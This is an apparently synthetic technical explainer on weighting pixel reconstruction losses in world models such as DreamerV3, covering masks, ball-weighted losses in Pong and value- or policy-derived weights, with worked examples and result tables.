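# Reweighting reconstruction losses toward task-relevant pixels

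## What a reconstruction loss rewards and how pixel weights change it

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, will observe after each of its actions, and often what reward it will get. Many world models learn from camera images by compression. One part of the network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, another part reconstructs the image from those numbers, and training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction. The reconstruction loss measures that difference. It usually weights every pixel equally, so a model can reach a low loss while leaving out a small object that the task depends on. Reweighting the loss means multiplying some pixels' errors by a larger factor than others'. If the object's pixels get the larger factor, leaving the object out raises the loss more.

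### The world model and its losses

Much of the research on this problem builds on Dreamer, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation, DreamerV3, in full. At each time step t, an encoder turns the current image xₜ into a set of numbers zₜ. A recurrent network computes a second set, hₜ, from hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁ and the previous action. Together, zₜ and hₜ make up the latent state sₜ. From sₜ, one small network predicts the reward, another predicts whether the episode continues, and a decoder reconstructs the image. A dynamics predictor also predicts zₜ from hₜ alone, so the model can start from one latent state and predict later ones from a series of actions, without new images.

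The agent learns its behavior inside these runs. Starting from a recorded moment, DreamerV3 generates a short trajectory of latent states and predicted rewards, with a horizon of 16 steps. An actor network picks the actions, and a critic network estimates the return, the total reward still to come. Neither network receives images, in these runs or in the real environment, so if the latent state contains no information about a ball, the actor cannot respond to the ball. Such an omission matters more when the agent practices only inside the model, because it gets no real practice that might expose the omission. Dreamer 4 trains this way. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, presents it as the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* purely from offline data.

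The decoder's job is to shape the latent state during training. Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Dreaming*, point out that it has a great many parameters and that neither planning nor policy learning uses it. Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Make the Pertinent Salient*, call reconstruction a heuristic for shaping the latent state, one that works to the extent that the images consist of task-relevant content. When the images contain mostly distractors (visible content that varies but is irrelevant to the task), reconstruction fills the latent state with them.

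Reconstruction is still a powerful heuristic. Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on 14 tasks while preventing either the reward and value signals or the reconstruction signal from shaping the latent state, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. This is a good reason to keep the decoder and to care about what its loss rewards.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HarmonyDream*, write the training objective of such a model as a weighted sum of three losses. With a, b and c as the coefficients, it reads:

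L = a · L(image) + b · L(reward) + c · L(dynamics)

and in Dreamer's notation the three parts are:

L(image) = −log p(xₜ | sₜ)

L(reward) = −log p(rₜ | sₜ)

L(dynamics) = KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ]

The first two terms are small when the model gives high probability to the image and reward that actually occurred. The third is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution over zₜ, computed with the image, is from the dynamics predictor's distribution, computed without it. DreamerV3 sets a and b to 1 and adds a term for whether the episode continues. It also splits the dynamics loss into two copies, one with coefficient 1 that moves the prediction toward the encoder's distribution and one with coefficient 0.1 that moves the encoder's distribution toward the prediction.

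Ma and colleagues measured a reward loss about a hundred times smaller than the image loss. A color frame of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, while the reward is one number. To address this, they let training adjust a, b and c, which changes the balance between the losses but still weights every pixel in the image loss equally.

### The weighted loss

If the decoder's output is the center of a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread, then −log p(xₜ | sₜ) reduces, apart from constants, to a sum of squared errors over the pixels i:

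L(image) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the real value of the pixel and x̂ᵢ the redrawn one. The weighted form puts a factor in front of each term:

L(image) = Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The factor wᵢ is the pixel weight, and the plain loss is the case where every wᵢ equals 1. In the Gaussian interpretation, using a weight of wᵢ is equivalent to assuming a noise variance of 1/(2wᵢ) at that pixel, so a high weight means that errors there are assumed unlikely to be noise. Equal weights treat an error in the sky as exactly as important as an error on the ball.

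Suppose n pixels brighten and darken together, each with variance v, and the latent state does not encode the change. The decoder's best output is then the average, and the expected squared error is n · v. This error is proportional to an object's area and to the square of its contrast. Halving an object's width and height cuts the error from omitting it to a quarter, and so does halving its contrast. Omitting an object that exactly matches the brightness of its background adds no error, even if the task depends on it.

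*Representation Learning*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's book *Deep Learning*, gives an example with images from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. An autoencoder, which is an encoder and decoder with no dynamics, learned to compress a robot's camera images by minimizing mean squared error. It reconstructed the table scene but left out the ping-pong ball, whose position the robot needed to know. The same robot could handle baseballs, which cover more pixels. The chapter attributes the failure to limited capacity combined with a loss under which something counts as salient only if it changes the brightness of many pixels. It adds that a model can't store everything because a scene has far too many causes, down to the smallest objects in the background. People don't record them all either, and routinely miss changes unrelated to what they are doing.

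Okada and Taniguchi found the same failure in the original Dreamer and named it object vanishing. On five simulated robotics tasks, including two they designed to represent industrial work, Dreamer reconstructed small or thin objects in the wrong place or not at all. They argue that these objects contribute insignificant error compared with larger objects and uninformative textures, so the encoder gets only a weak signal to record them.

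The problem also occurs in newer and larger models. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained DreamerV3 on the video game Pong, froze the resulting world model, and let an independently trained controller play inside it. The ball disappeared from the generated frames, even though the world model had 223 million parameters and Pong is a simple game with two paddles, a ball and a plain background.

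### A ball against a background

A small example shows how large a weight has to be. Each frame is a grayscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 pixels, and the latent state can store only one number. The background brightness changes 3,000 pixels together, each with variance 0.01. Independently, a ball changes 4 pixels together, each with variance 1. The encoder and decoder are linear, which prevents them from, for example, storing both values in the digits of one number.

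Omitting the background adds 3,000 × 0.01 = 30 to the loss, while omitting the ball adds 4 × 1 = 4. Training that reaches the minimum therefore uses the one number for the background and leaves a loss of 4. The ball has ten times the contrast of the background, and so a hundred times the variance per pixel, but the background has 750 times the area.

Now let each ball pixel have weight w(ball) and every other pixel weight w(rest). Omitting the ball costs 4 · w(ball) and omitting the background costs 30 · w(rest), so the latent state stores the ball only if

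w(ball) / w(rest) > 7.5

which is the area ratio of 750 divided by the variance ratio of 100. At a ratio of 7.4 the ball is still missing. In this linear setting there is no gradual improvement on the way: the stored number belongs to the background up to the threshold and to the ball beyond it.

Scaling the weights so that they average one shifts emphasis between pixels without adding to the total. These unit-mean weights satisfy 4 · w(ball) + 4,092 · w(rest) = 4,096. At the threshold, they are about 7.45 on the ball and 0.994 everywhere else. Although the weight on each of the other 4,092 pixels falls by only about 0.6 percent, the latent state no longer records the background's brightness at all.

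One fixed set of weights is enough in this example because the ball stays in one place. When the ball moves, as it does in practice, the high weights have to move with it, so some method has to locate the ball in every training image.

### When weights make a difference

If the latent state can hold two numbers instead of one and training runs to the end, the state stores both the ball and the background. The loss falls to zero, and any choice of positive weights gives the same result.

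For a given latent state, the prediction that minimizes the average of wᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² is the mean of xᵢ, whatever the value of the positive constant wᵢ. MIT's *Autoencoders*, a chapter of lecture notes, suggests thinking of the summed loss as many prediction tasks, one for each dimension of the input. Fixed positive weights set priorities among these tasks, so they affect the result only when the tasks compete for limited capacity, limited training, or both.

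In Dreamer, capacity depends on the dynamics loss as well as the length of the latent state. Whatever the encoder records beyond the dynamics predictor's guess adds to this loss, so recording a detail is worthwhile only if it reduces the image loss by more than it adds. Hafner and colleagues explain that complex scenes full of needless detail need a heavier penalty on recorded information than simple graphics in which individual pixels matter, so earlier world models needed a different setting for each. DreamerV3 uses a small coefficient and ignores the dynamics losses while they are below 1 nat, about 1.44 bits.

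The absolute size of the pixel weights matters as well as their ratio. Doubling every weight doubles how much the model reduces its loss by recording a fact, but leaves the penalty for recording it unchanged. Raising the ball's weight without lowering the others therefore also strengthens the image loss relative to the dynamics and reward losses, which makes it impossible to tell from the result which change helped. Scaling the weights to have a mean of one removes most of this confusion.

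Limited training can leave the ball out of the latent state even when there is ample room for it. Each pixel's correction to the network is proportional to wᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ), and all pixels share one encoder, so early updates mostly follow the pixels that dominate the sum. The ball's share may be too small for the encoder to learn it before training stops. This probably explains the Pong result better than limited capacity does. A static background takes up no room in the latent state, since the decoder can learn it, and a model with 223 million parameters should have space for a ball and two paddles, but Lu and colleagues trained it for only 25,000 updates.

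The cancellation also has a condition that is easy to overlook: the weight must not depend on what the model is trying to predict. Weights that follow a ball break this condition. Suppose that, as far as the latent state can tell, a pixel has probability p of containing the ball, with brightness 1, and otherwise has brightness 0. The plain loss has its minimum at p. If the pixel gets weight w when the ball is there and weight 1 when it is not, the minimum moves to

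x̂ = p·w / (p·w + 1 − p)

For p = 0.01 and w = 100 this is about 0.5, so the decoder draws a half-bright ball at every place where the ball has a one percent chance of being. Besides making a moving object count more in the loss, a high weight therefore biases the picture toward showing the object while its position is uncertain.

Lu and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much weight is too much. To the ordinary image loss they added a second squared-error term, averaged over only the ball's pixels and multiplied by a coefficient λ. Where the original loss is a sum rather than a mean, they also multiplied the new term by the number of values in the image so that the two terms had the same scale. For a ball of n pixels in a 64 by 64 frame, this is the same as giving each ball pixel a weight of 1 + 4,096·λ/n and every other pixel a weight of 1. The weights average 1 + λ, so they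 are close to unit-mean only when λ is small.

They then trained new policies on images from each frozen world model and tested them in the real game, where a score of −21 means losing every point. The table gives the results for DreamerV3, with training data collected by two other agents, DIAMOND and STORM. The second column shows the weight each λ implies for a four-pixel ball.

| λ | Weight of a ball pixel (n = 4) | Return, DIAMOND's data | Return, STORM's data |
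|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −19.2 | −18.6 |
| 0.01 | 11 | −21.0 | −15.2 |
| 0.1 | 103 | −13.4 | −20.2 |
| 1 | 1,025 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

Each figure is a mean over three training runs, and some of the spreads are wide (the −15.2 has a standard deviation of 9.4), so the ordering of the middle rows is not very reliable. The results in the last row, at λ = 1, are more consistent. The policies lost every point on both sets of data and did worse than with no extra weight. One possible reason is the bias toward drawing balls. At a weight of 1,025, a pixel with a one percent chance of containing the ball is drawn at 91 percent of the ball's brightness, and a policy cannot learn to hit a ball that seems to be in several places. The best coefficient also differed tenfold between the two sets of recordings, although both were of the same game.

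The size of the weights w takes tuning, but deciding who or what should set them is harder and comes first. In the worked example, nothing in the image statistics marks the ball as important. A scene in which the four pixels are a flickering lamp and the background brightness is a warning signal could have the same variances, and there minimizing the plain loss would preserve the right information. The information that distinguishes the two scenes has to come from outside the reconstruction loss, and researchers disagree about the source. It could be a person who points at the ball, the agent's own policy or reward, the motion in the scene and the effects of the agent's actions, or a second network that evaluates the image.

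## People mark the objects that matter with masks

People are the most direct source of information about which pixels matter to a task. Someone who sets up a robot to press the button on a coffee machine knows that the arm and the machine matter and that the wall behind them does not. They can outline the arm and the machine in an image to produce a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to those objects. Kim and colleagues base Segmentation Dreamer on the premise that designers of robotics tasks can usually name the relevant objects easily.

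An agent that must infer relevance from reward is much worse off. In a sparse-reward task, the reward stays at zero until the agent succeeds, and the agent can hardly succeed while its latent state omits the object it must handle.

Marking images takes little effort by comparison. In *ViSaRL*, Liang, Thomason and Bıyık (2024) asked a person to click on the pixels that mattered for a task, then trained a network on the resulting relevance maps to predict maps for new images. In a workshop version of the work, Liang and colleagues reported marking 30 images per task, with about 25 clicks and 30 seconds to a minute per image. That is at most half an hour per task, whereas Kim and colleagues' agents train for up to a million steps.

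ViSaRL uses reconstruction without a world model. An autoencoder receives a quarter of the patches from an image and its relevance map and learns to reconstruct both, and a policy then learns from the autoencoder's output. Across four simulated manipulation tasks, average success was 48 percent without the maps and 57 percent when only the autoencoder's training used them, with spreads of about ten points. It reached 65 percent when the policy also received the maps. On a real robot arm, with 10 marked images per task, the maps raised success from 14 of 40 trials to 27.

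Liang and colleagues also tried a predictor trained on a large general dataset of eye-catching objects, with no marks from the task. It found the robot arm but missed the drawer handle and the goal. This supports asking someone who knows the task to mark the objects, because the handle matters but doesn't stand out.

### A masked image as the target

Segmentation Dreamer is DreamerV3 with a different picture to reconstruct. The encoder still receives the full camera image. The decoder's target keeps the pixels inside the mask and sets all others to zero. With mᵢ equal to 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, the loss is

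L(image) = Σᵢ (mᵢ xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

This differs from using the mask as a pixel weight, which would give Σᵢ mᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)². In Segmentation Dreamer every pixel keeps a weight of 1, but the target's background is now constant, so recording the real background in the latent state no longer reduces the loss. In the earlier example, where the model can store only one number, omitting the background would add 0 to the loss instead of 30, so the model would use that number for the ball without any weight having to be tuned.

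The two losses also treat position differently. Suppose a plain white ball moves around the image and pixels outside its mask have zero weight. A decoder that outputs an all-white image then makes no error, wherever the ball is, so the latent state doesn't need to record the ball's position. With a masked target, the all-white image is wrong at every pixel outside the ball. The target's black background also makes an object stand out if it blends into its real background, although a black object would disappear.

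Only training requires masks, and the finished agent works from ordinary camera images. A simulator can supply exact masks. For when exact masks aren't available, Kim and colleagues adapted segmentation models, which are networks that outline objects in images. They used one example image with the objects marked to adapt PerSAM, and 5 or 10 to adapt SegFormer. The examples came from the simulator to keep the experiments reproducible, but a person could easily mark that few by hand.

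They tested the method on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots, after replacing the backgrounds with videos of driving. DreamerV3 failed at all six. On most tasks, Segmentation Dreamer with exact masks did about as well as DreamerV3 did with the original backgrounds.

The best evidence for the approach comes from a version of Cartpole in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and gets a reward only while the pole stands. This task had the least informative reward, and the masks made the most difference there. Kim and colleagues compared Segmentation Dreamer with four methods that receive no masks: DreamerPro, RePo, TIA and TD-MPC2. None of the four solved the task with the videos in the background, while Segmentation Dreamer came close to what DreamerV3 achieved without the videos. The comparison is unequal because only Segmentation Dreamer received information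 about what matters, but supplying that information is the point of the approach.

### When the masks are wrong

Segmentation models make mistakes, and a world model trained on masked targets learns from those mistakes. If the segmentation model misses a leg of the simulated cheetah, the target is black where the leg should be, and the world model learns to leave the leg out. PerSAM and SegFormer process each frame separately, so parts of the body can also appear and disappear from one frame to the next.

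Kim and colleagues reduce the damage with what they call a selective loss. A second decoder predicts the mask from the latent state, and a pixel counts as relevant when its predicted value exceeds a threshold of 0.9. Training then skips the image loss at every pixel that the second decoder marks as relevant and the segmentation model does not:

skipped pixels = (marked by the second decoder) \ (marked by the segmentation model)

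The disputed pixels get a weight of 0 and all others get 1. The second decoder can do better than the masks it learns from because the latent state carries information across frames, so its prediction often includes a leg that is missing from one mask. This repair recovers missing parts but keeps background that the segmentation model has marked by mistake, and it probably can't recover an object that the segmentation model misses every time.

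The table gives the final returns with PerSAM masks, as means and standard errors over four training runs. Returns in these tasks range from 0 to 1,000. The third column is for an agent trained with the masked image as both target and input, and the last column is for an agent trained with a masked target but without the selective loss.

| Task | Segmentation Dreamer | Masked input as well | No selective loss |
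|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 730 ± 75 | 565 ± 108 | 719 ± 62 |
| Cartpole Swingup, sparse reward | 521 ± 92 | 457 ± 151 | 408 ± 114 |
| Cheetah Run | 619 ± 35 | 524 ± 37 | 486 ± 58 |
| Hopper Stand | 846 ± 27 | 689 ± 39 | 790 ± 51 |
| Reacher Easy | 597 ± 97 | 642 ± 116 | 415 ± 50 |
| Walker Run | 730 ± 13 | 589 ± 28 | 557 ± 51 |

The selective loss has the higher mean on all six tasks. The gain is clear on Walker Run and fairly clear on Cheetah Run, but on the sparse Cartpole task it is smaller than the uncertainty. Kim and colleagues also stop the second decoder's errors from changing the latent state, which matters about as much. When they let those errors change it, the return fell from 619 to 376 on Cheetah Run and from 521 to 112 on sparse Cartpole. Predicted masks are coarser than the masked images and lack details the model needs to predict movement.

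Reacher Easy, in which an arm has to reach a target, is the task where PerSAM failed. The relevant objects are small, and one marked example was not enough to segment them well. A mask shifted sideways by one pixel misses half of a ball two pixels wide, but only a twentieth of a body 20 pixels wide. Masks are therefore least reliable for the objects that a model trained with a plain reconstruction loss is most likely to leave out.

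Masking the input did worse on five of the six tasks, and the agent's return fell faster when the masks were poor. In ViSaRL, multiplying the input image by the relevance map similarly lowered average success from 46 to 36 percent in an agent with a simpler encoder. An error in the input hides something from the agent when it has to act, while errors in the target can average out over training.

Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, give another reason to leave the input whole. They consider it easy to mark the agent but impractical to list in advance every object it may interact with. This conflicts with Kim and colleagues' premise, but one of Kim and colleagues' results favors Fechner and colleagues' view. On Cheetah Run, even exact masks fell short of DreamerV3 on a clean background, probably because the designers had marked the cheetah but not the ground it runs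 on.

Fechner and colleagues therefore mark only the agent. Their model learns from video without action labels, by inferring the action between two frames and using it to predict the later frame. They average the loss over the agent's pixels alone. On simulated robots with moving backgrounds, this raised the average return from 8 percent of an expert's to 38 percent with exact masks, and to 36 percent with masks from the segmentation model SAM 2.1, which needed only a box around the agent in the first frame. Segmentation errors had little effect here, perhaps because the agent is a large object. Marking only the agent would be riskier for a world model, since the loss would not directly train it to represent a ball that the agent has not yet touched.

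Simulation avoids segmentation errors because it provides exact masks. In the 2025 journal version of their work, Kim and colleagues used such masks to train a lane-following robot in a simulator with deliberately varied scenery, then ran it on a real track without further training. The masks made training more efficient and improved the robot's performance on the real track.

### Extra weight on the ball in Pong

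Instead of removing the background, Lu and colleagues put extra weight on the ball, in a method they call Concept-Guided Spatial Regularization. The term that they add to the ordinary image loss is λ · L(region), with

L(region) = Σᵢ mᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / max(1, Σᵢ mᵢ)

where i runs over all the values in the image, three per pixel in a color frame. The denominator turns the sum into an average over the object, so it no longer matters whether the object covers 4 pixels or 400. Contrast still matters as before.

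This form also tolerates a missing mask better than Segmentation Dreamer does. If the segmentation model misses the ball in a frame, the extra term is zero and the ordinary loss remains, whereas Segmentation Dreamer's masked target would show a scene without a ball.

What a given λ does depends on whether the code sums or averages the ordinary image loss. Let the image have N values and the object n. An averaged loss gives every value a weight of 1/N, and the new term adds λ/n for the object. A summed loss gives every value a weight of 1, and the new term again adds λ/n. The weight of the object relative to the background is therefore

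1 + λN/n if the image loss is an average

1 + λ/n if the image loss is a sum

For a four-pixel ball in a 64 by 64 color frame, N is 12,288 and n is 12. At λ = 0.1, the ball's relative weight is about 103 in the first case and 1.008 in the second, which is practically no change. DreamerV3 sums its image loss, so Lu and colleagues multiply the extra term by N. This makes the ball's weight relative to the background comparable between models. The balance between the image loss and the reward and dynamics losses is still not comparable, because the extra term in DreamerV3 is then N times larger in absolute size.

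The masks took little manual work. Lu and colleagues marked the ball in a small set of frames and inserted these into each stretch of recorded play. They used the video segmentation model SAM 2 to extend the marks to the neighboring frames, then removed the inserted frames.

Lu and colleagues tested five world models: DreamerV3; DIAMOND, which generates pixels directly; TWISTER and STORM, which predict latent states with transformers; and Simulus, which predicts discrete image codes. All five belong to agents that play far better than new policies trained in their frozen world models. Lu and colleagues trained each model three times with the ball term and three times without it, on the same 100,000 steps of play by the DIAMOND agent. They again measured the real-game return, which ranges from −21 to 21, of new policies trained on the frozen models' images.

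The table's columns for DIAMOND's data show this main result. The columns for STORM's data come from a second set of recordings and use the same λ. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

| World model | λ | DIAMOND's data, plain | DIAMOND's data, ball term | STORM's data, plain | STORM's data, ball term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.1 | −19.2 ± 3.2 | −13.4 ± 1.7 | −18.6 ± 2.5 | −20.2 ± 0.7 |
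| DIAMOND | 0.01 | −9.6 ± 4.5 | −1.0 ± 4.2 | −19.7 ± 0.6 | −17.4 ± 2.7 |
| TWISTER | 1 | −20.3 ± 0.9 | −8.3 ± 10.5 | −21.0 ± 0.0 | −21.0 ± 0.0 |
| Simulus | 0.01 | −16.8 ± 3.8 | −5.1 ± 5.7 | 1.0 ± 8.1 | 2.8 ± 0.9 |
| STORM | 0.01 | −21.0 ± 0.0 | −21.0 ± 0.0 | −21.0 ± 0.0 | −21.0 ± 0.0 |

On DIAMOND's data, four of the five models gain between 6 and 12 points, but these gains are probably overstated. For each model, Lu and colleagues tried λ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and kept the value with the highest mean return, the same measure they report as the result. With three runs per setting and standard deviations as large as 10.5, the best of three settings will look good partly by luck.

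STORM's data are a fairer test because λ was chosen on other recordings. DIAMOND gains 2.3 points and Simulus 1.8, TWISTER gains nothing, and DreamerV3 loses 1.6. Each of these four models also does better on STORM's data with some nonzero λ than with zero, but finding that λ again requires picking the best of three values after seeing the results. For Simulus, changing the recordings raised the return by 17.8 points, more than the ball term did for any model.

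The ball term probably helps, since the ball also behaved visibly better in games generated by DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER. But marking the ball only specifies where to put the weight. The amount had to come from returns in the real game, so this method still relies partly on reward.

### Predicting masks instead of images

A model can also discard the appearance of the marked objects and keep only their outlines. *Mask World Model* (Lou, Chi and colleagues, 2026) trains a video model to predict future masks from four camera frames and a written instruction. ICML, a machine learning conference, accepted the paper as *Predicting What Matters*. An automatic labeler outlines the robot arm and the task's objects in the training videos and gives each a fixed color, so an existing video model can process the masks as simple pictures. A second stage of training drops the masks and adjusts the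 whole model to predict the robot's actions, so the finished robot can work from its cameras without the labeler.

On four tasks with a real arm, the mask-based system succeeded in 67.5 percent of trials, against 38.8 percent for π0, a general robot policy, and 23.8 percent for GE-ACT, which predicts ordinary video. These systems differ in more than what they predict, so comparing simpler versions in simulation is more informative. When a separate network read the actions off the generated frames, switching from images to masks raised success from 67.5 to 81.0 percent on the LIBERO benchmark. When the actions came from the video model's internal features, success averaged 91.8 percent with masks and 91.9 percent with images across the four test suites. The paper's text gives 87.3 percent for the image version and so reports a gain from masks. Masks may therefore help mainly when errors in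 the generated pictures feed directly into the actions. All the experiments used one random seed.

The real robot also remained sensitive to things that the masks leave out. Success fell from 67.5 to 27.5 percent with an unfamiliar tablecloth, to 42.5 percent with objects in new colors, and to 56.3 percent under different lighting, though it was still higher than for π0 and GE-ACT under the same changes. The tablecloth could affect the robot even though no mask contained one, because the encoder still receives the whole image and Lou and colleagues collected the demonstrations for these tasks under one visual condition. Removing the background from the target means that training no longer rewards the encoder for recording it, but doesn't ensure that the encoder will respond in the same way to a background it has never seen. Kim and colleagues had trained with 100 different background videos,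 which gave their encoder practice at ignoring them.

### Rules and objects that nobody can outline

Lu and colleagues state that their mask-based method requires concepts that someone knows in advance and can assign to pixels, so it is a poor fit for rules and physical mechanisms that have no particular place in the image. For example, no region of a Pong frame contains the rule that the ball bounces off a paddle.

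The objection is weaker when a rule's effects appear in the marked pixels. If a model predicts that the ball will pass through the paddle, the ball is in the wrong place in the following frames, and a higher weight on the ball increases the loss from that error. But training has to connect the marked pixels to predictions over time. DreamerV3 does this indirectly. The ball term trains the encoder to record the ball, and the dynamics loss then penalizes failures to predict what the encoder recorded. With the ball term, the ball in DreamerV3's generated games stayed visible and rebounded plausibly.

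Simulus lacks this connection. It first learns to turn images into codes, then trains a separate model of how the codes change. The ball term applies only to the first step. Its returns improved on DIAMOND's data, but its generated games did not look clearly better. STORM instead responded poorly to the player's actions, and extra weight on the ball's pixels does little to correct that. Extra weight on the paddle might have helped more. Lu and colleagues made masks for both paddles but used only the ball's mask in their main experiments.

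Masks help even less with a rule that has no visible effect in the marked region, such as a hidden timer that decides when a door unlocks. A person can mark the door, but its pixels look the same until the timer runs out.

Some relevant objects are also hard to mark even when they are visible. In driving, for example, Kim and colleagues note that any obstacle matters and no one can list all possible obstacles beforehand. Their segmentation model can also confuse a relevant object with a similar-looking distractor, so they suggest adding a method that detects which objects the agent can control. They place Atari games outside their method's scope because people may not know what matters in them or may find it hard to express as a mask. Pong is an exception because people can easily identify the ball. Lu and colleagues regard even this reliance on human knowledge as a limitation and argue that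 more general methods should use additional computation to discover the important concepts automatically.

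## The agent's own policy, value or reward sets the weights

The reward is an obvious source of weights because it already defines the goal of a reinforcement learning task, so no one has to mark objects. The world model has to be accurate about any part of the image where a change would alter the agent's actions or expected return, even if nobody thought to list that part, and it can be wrong about the rest. The argument is strongest where masks are hard to specify, as in driving. The weights can also vary by degree and over time, so that a cyclist at the far end of the street gets a small weight at first and a larger one as the car approaches.

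### Weights from the value function

Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022) turned this argument into a loss called VaGraM in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They illustrate its aim with a car whose model has to predict whether pedestrians will step into the road but can ignore the clouds.

VaGraM predicts states instead of images. A state here is a short list of numbers, such as the joint angles and speeds of a simulated robot. A value function V estimates the return that the agent can expect from a state. An earlier method, value-aware model learning, trained the model to predict next states that have the right value:

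L = (V(s′) − V(ŝ))²

where s′ is the real next state and ŝ the predicted one. This is exactly what the argument calls for, but it works badly with neural networks. Many different states have the same value, so a prediction can be far from the real next state and still have a loss of zero. It can even lie in a region that the agent has never visited, where no data have trained V and its values are arbitrary. The next update of V can then make the same prediction badly wrong. On a simulated pendulum, a small neural network trained with this loss fitted the first value function, then diverged rapidly once V changed.

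VaGraM avoids the problem by using V only at real next states. Close to s′, the error in value is approximately

V(ŝ) − V(s′) ≈ Σₖ gₖ (ŝₖ − s′ₖ)

where gₖ is the derivative of V with respect to the k-th state variable at s′. Squaring this sum would not be enough, because errors in different variables can cancel. If the derivatives are 3 and 1, errors of 1 and −3 give a sum of zero, and so do errors of 100 and −300. VaGraM therefore squares each term before adding:

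L = Σₖ gₖ² (ŝₖ − s′ₖ)²

The errors of 1 and −3 now give a loss of 9 + 9 = 18. The formula is the weighted reconstruction loss applied to state variables instead of pixels, with a weight of gₖ² on variable k. As long as no derivative is zero, the real next state is the loss's only minimum.

Voelcker and colleagues tested the VaGraM loss on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 16 runs per setting. With a full-sized model of four layers of 200 units, VaGraM did no better than the usual unweighted loss. With two or three layers of 64 units, performance under the unweighted loss dropped quickly, and with the smallest model the robot could not stay upright, while VaGraM kept almost all of its original return. The weights mattered only when capacity was scarce, as the linear example of the ball and the background suggests.

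Voelcker and colleagues also added irrelevant variables to the state, each with complicated dynamics. Both losses worked with five of these variables. With 15, the robot trained with VaGraM still stayed upright and moved forward a little, while the one trained with the unweighted loss did no better than random actions. With 20, both failed. They attribute this to the value function, which was trained on too little data to separate the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones. The weights can only be as good as the value function, which in turn can only be as good as the reward. They restrict their proposal to tasks in which the reward captures what the designer wants.

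### From state variables to pixels

*Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) extends the idea to camera images by changing how DreamerV3 trains its world model. The method takes the weights from the policy instead of the value function. The value of a running robot's situation may depend mainly on simple cues, such as whether the robot has fallen over, but choosing its next action also requires details such as the distance from its foot to the ground.

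The policy outputs several numbers at once, such as a torque for each joint. Policy-Shaped Prediction adds up their expected values to get a single number a, then computes the derivative ∂a/∂xᵢ for every pixel xᵢ of the input image. The result is a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the action. Because the method adds the torques first, a pixel that raises one torque and lowers another by the same amount gets a derivative of zero, even though it affects the action.

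Saliency maps of this type are noisy, and two neighboring pixels on the same leg can have very different derivatives. Hutson and colleagues cap the largest one percent of values and then average within objects. A segmentation model, the Segment Anything Model (SAM), divides each image into segments, and any leftover pixels form a segment of their own. Every pixel gets the average absolute derivative of its segment:

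Wᵢ = average of |∂a/∂xⱼ| over all pixels j in the segment of i

The next step rescales these values to unit-mean weights. With N pixels in the image,

W′ᵢ = N · Wᵢ / Σⱼ Wⱼ

Finally, the method mixes the result with uniform weights:

W″ᵢ = 0.9 · W′ᵢ + 0.1

so that every pixel keeps a weight floor of 0.1. The floor matters most early on, when the policy is still poor and its derivatives are close to random. It also softens a circularity: if the latent state omits the ball, the policy can't respond to the ball, and the derivative at the ball's pixels stays near zero.

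For an image of four pixels, with two pixels in each segment, the calculation looks like this:

| Step | Pixel 1 (segment A) | Pixel 2 (segment A) | Pixel 3 (segment B) | Pixel 4 (segment B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute derivative | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average within the segment | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rescaled to a mean of one | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mixed with uniform weights | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

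Without the averaging, the final weights would be 2.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, and the second pixel would get the minimum weight even though it belongs to the most influential object.

The weights can be much more extreme than in the example when an object is small. If a four-pixel ball in a 64 by 64 image were the only segment with any influence on the policy, each of its pixels would get a weight of about 922 and every other pixel 0.1, a ratio of more than 9,000. In Lu and colleagues' Pong experiments, a ratio of about 1,000 was too much for DreamerV3. Conversely, if SAM fails to separate the ball from a background of 3,000 pixels, the averaging divides the ball's influence by about 750.

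Policy-Shaped Prediction also changes the encoder, separately from the pixel weights. DreamerV3's recurrent network already receives the agent's previous action as an input, so the encoder wastes capacity if it extracts the same information from the image. To discourage this, the method adds a small network, the adversarial action head, that learns to predict the previous action from the encoder's output, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. Hutson and colleagues compare this to efference copies, the signals an animal's nervous system uses to cancel out sensations caused by its own movements.

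### A background that follows the agent's actions

Random backgrounds are a weak test of a world model, because the model can't learn to predict them. Hutson and colleagues built a harder test by placing one of 2,500 images behind the simulated robot, each a 16 by 16 grid of randomly colored squares. The time elapsed in the episode (625 values) and the first component of the agent's previous action (sorted into 4 levels) determine which image appears. The background is therefore detailed, entirely predictable and useless for the task. DreamerV3 reproduced it almost perfectly but blurred or lost parts of the robot. DreamerV3 learned the task when the same images appeared in random order, so the images alone did not cause the problem.

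The table shows the mean and standard deviation of returns over three training runs. The maximum possible return is 1,000. DrQ-v2 is model-free, meaning it learns its policy directly from images without a world model.

| Task | Background | DreamerV3 | Policy-Shaped Prediction | DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | follows actions | 158 ± 46 | 383 ± 24 | 565 ± 36 |
| Hopper Stand | follows actions | 5 ± 4 | 129 ± 216 | 210 ± 354 |
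| Cheetah Run | unrelated video | 244 ± 81 | 409 ± 125 | 364 ± 61 |
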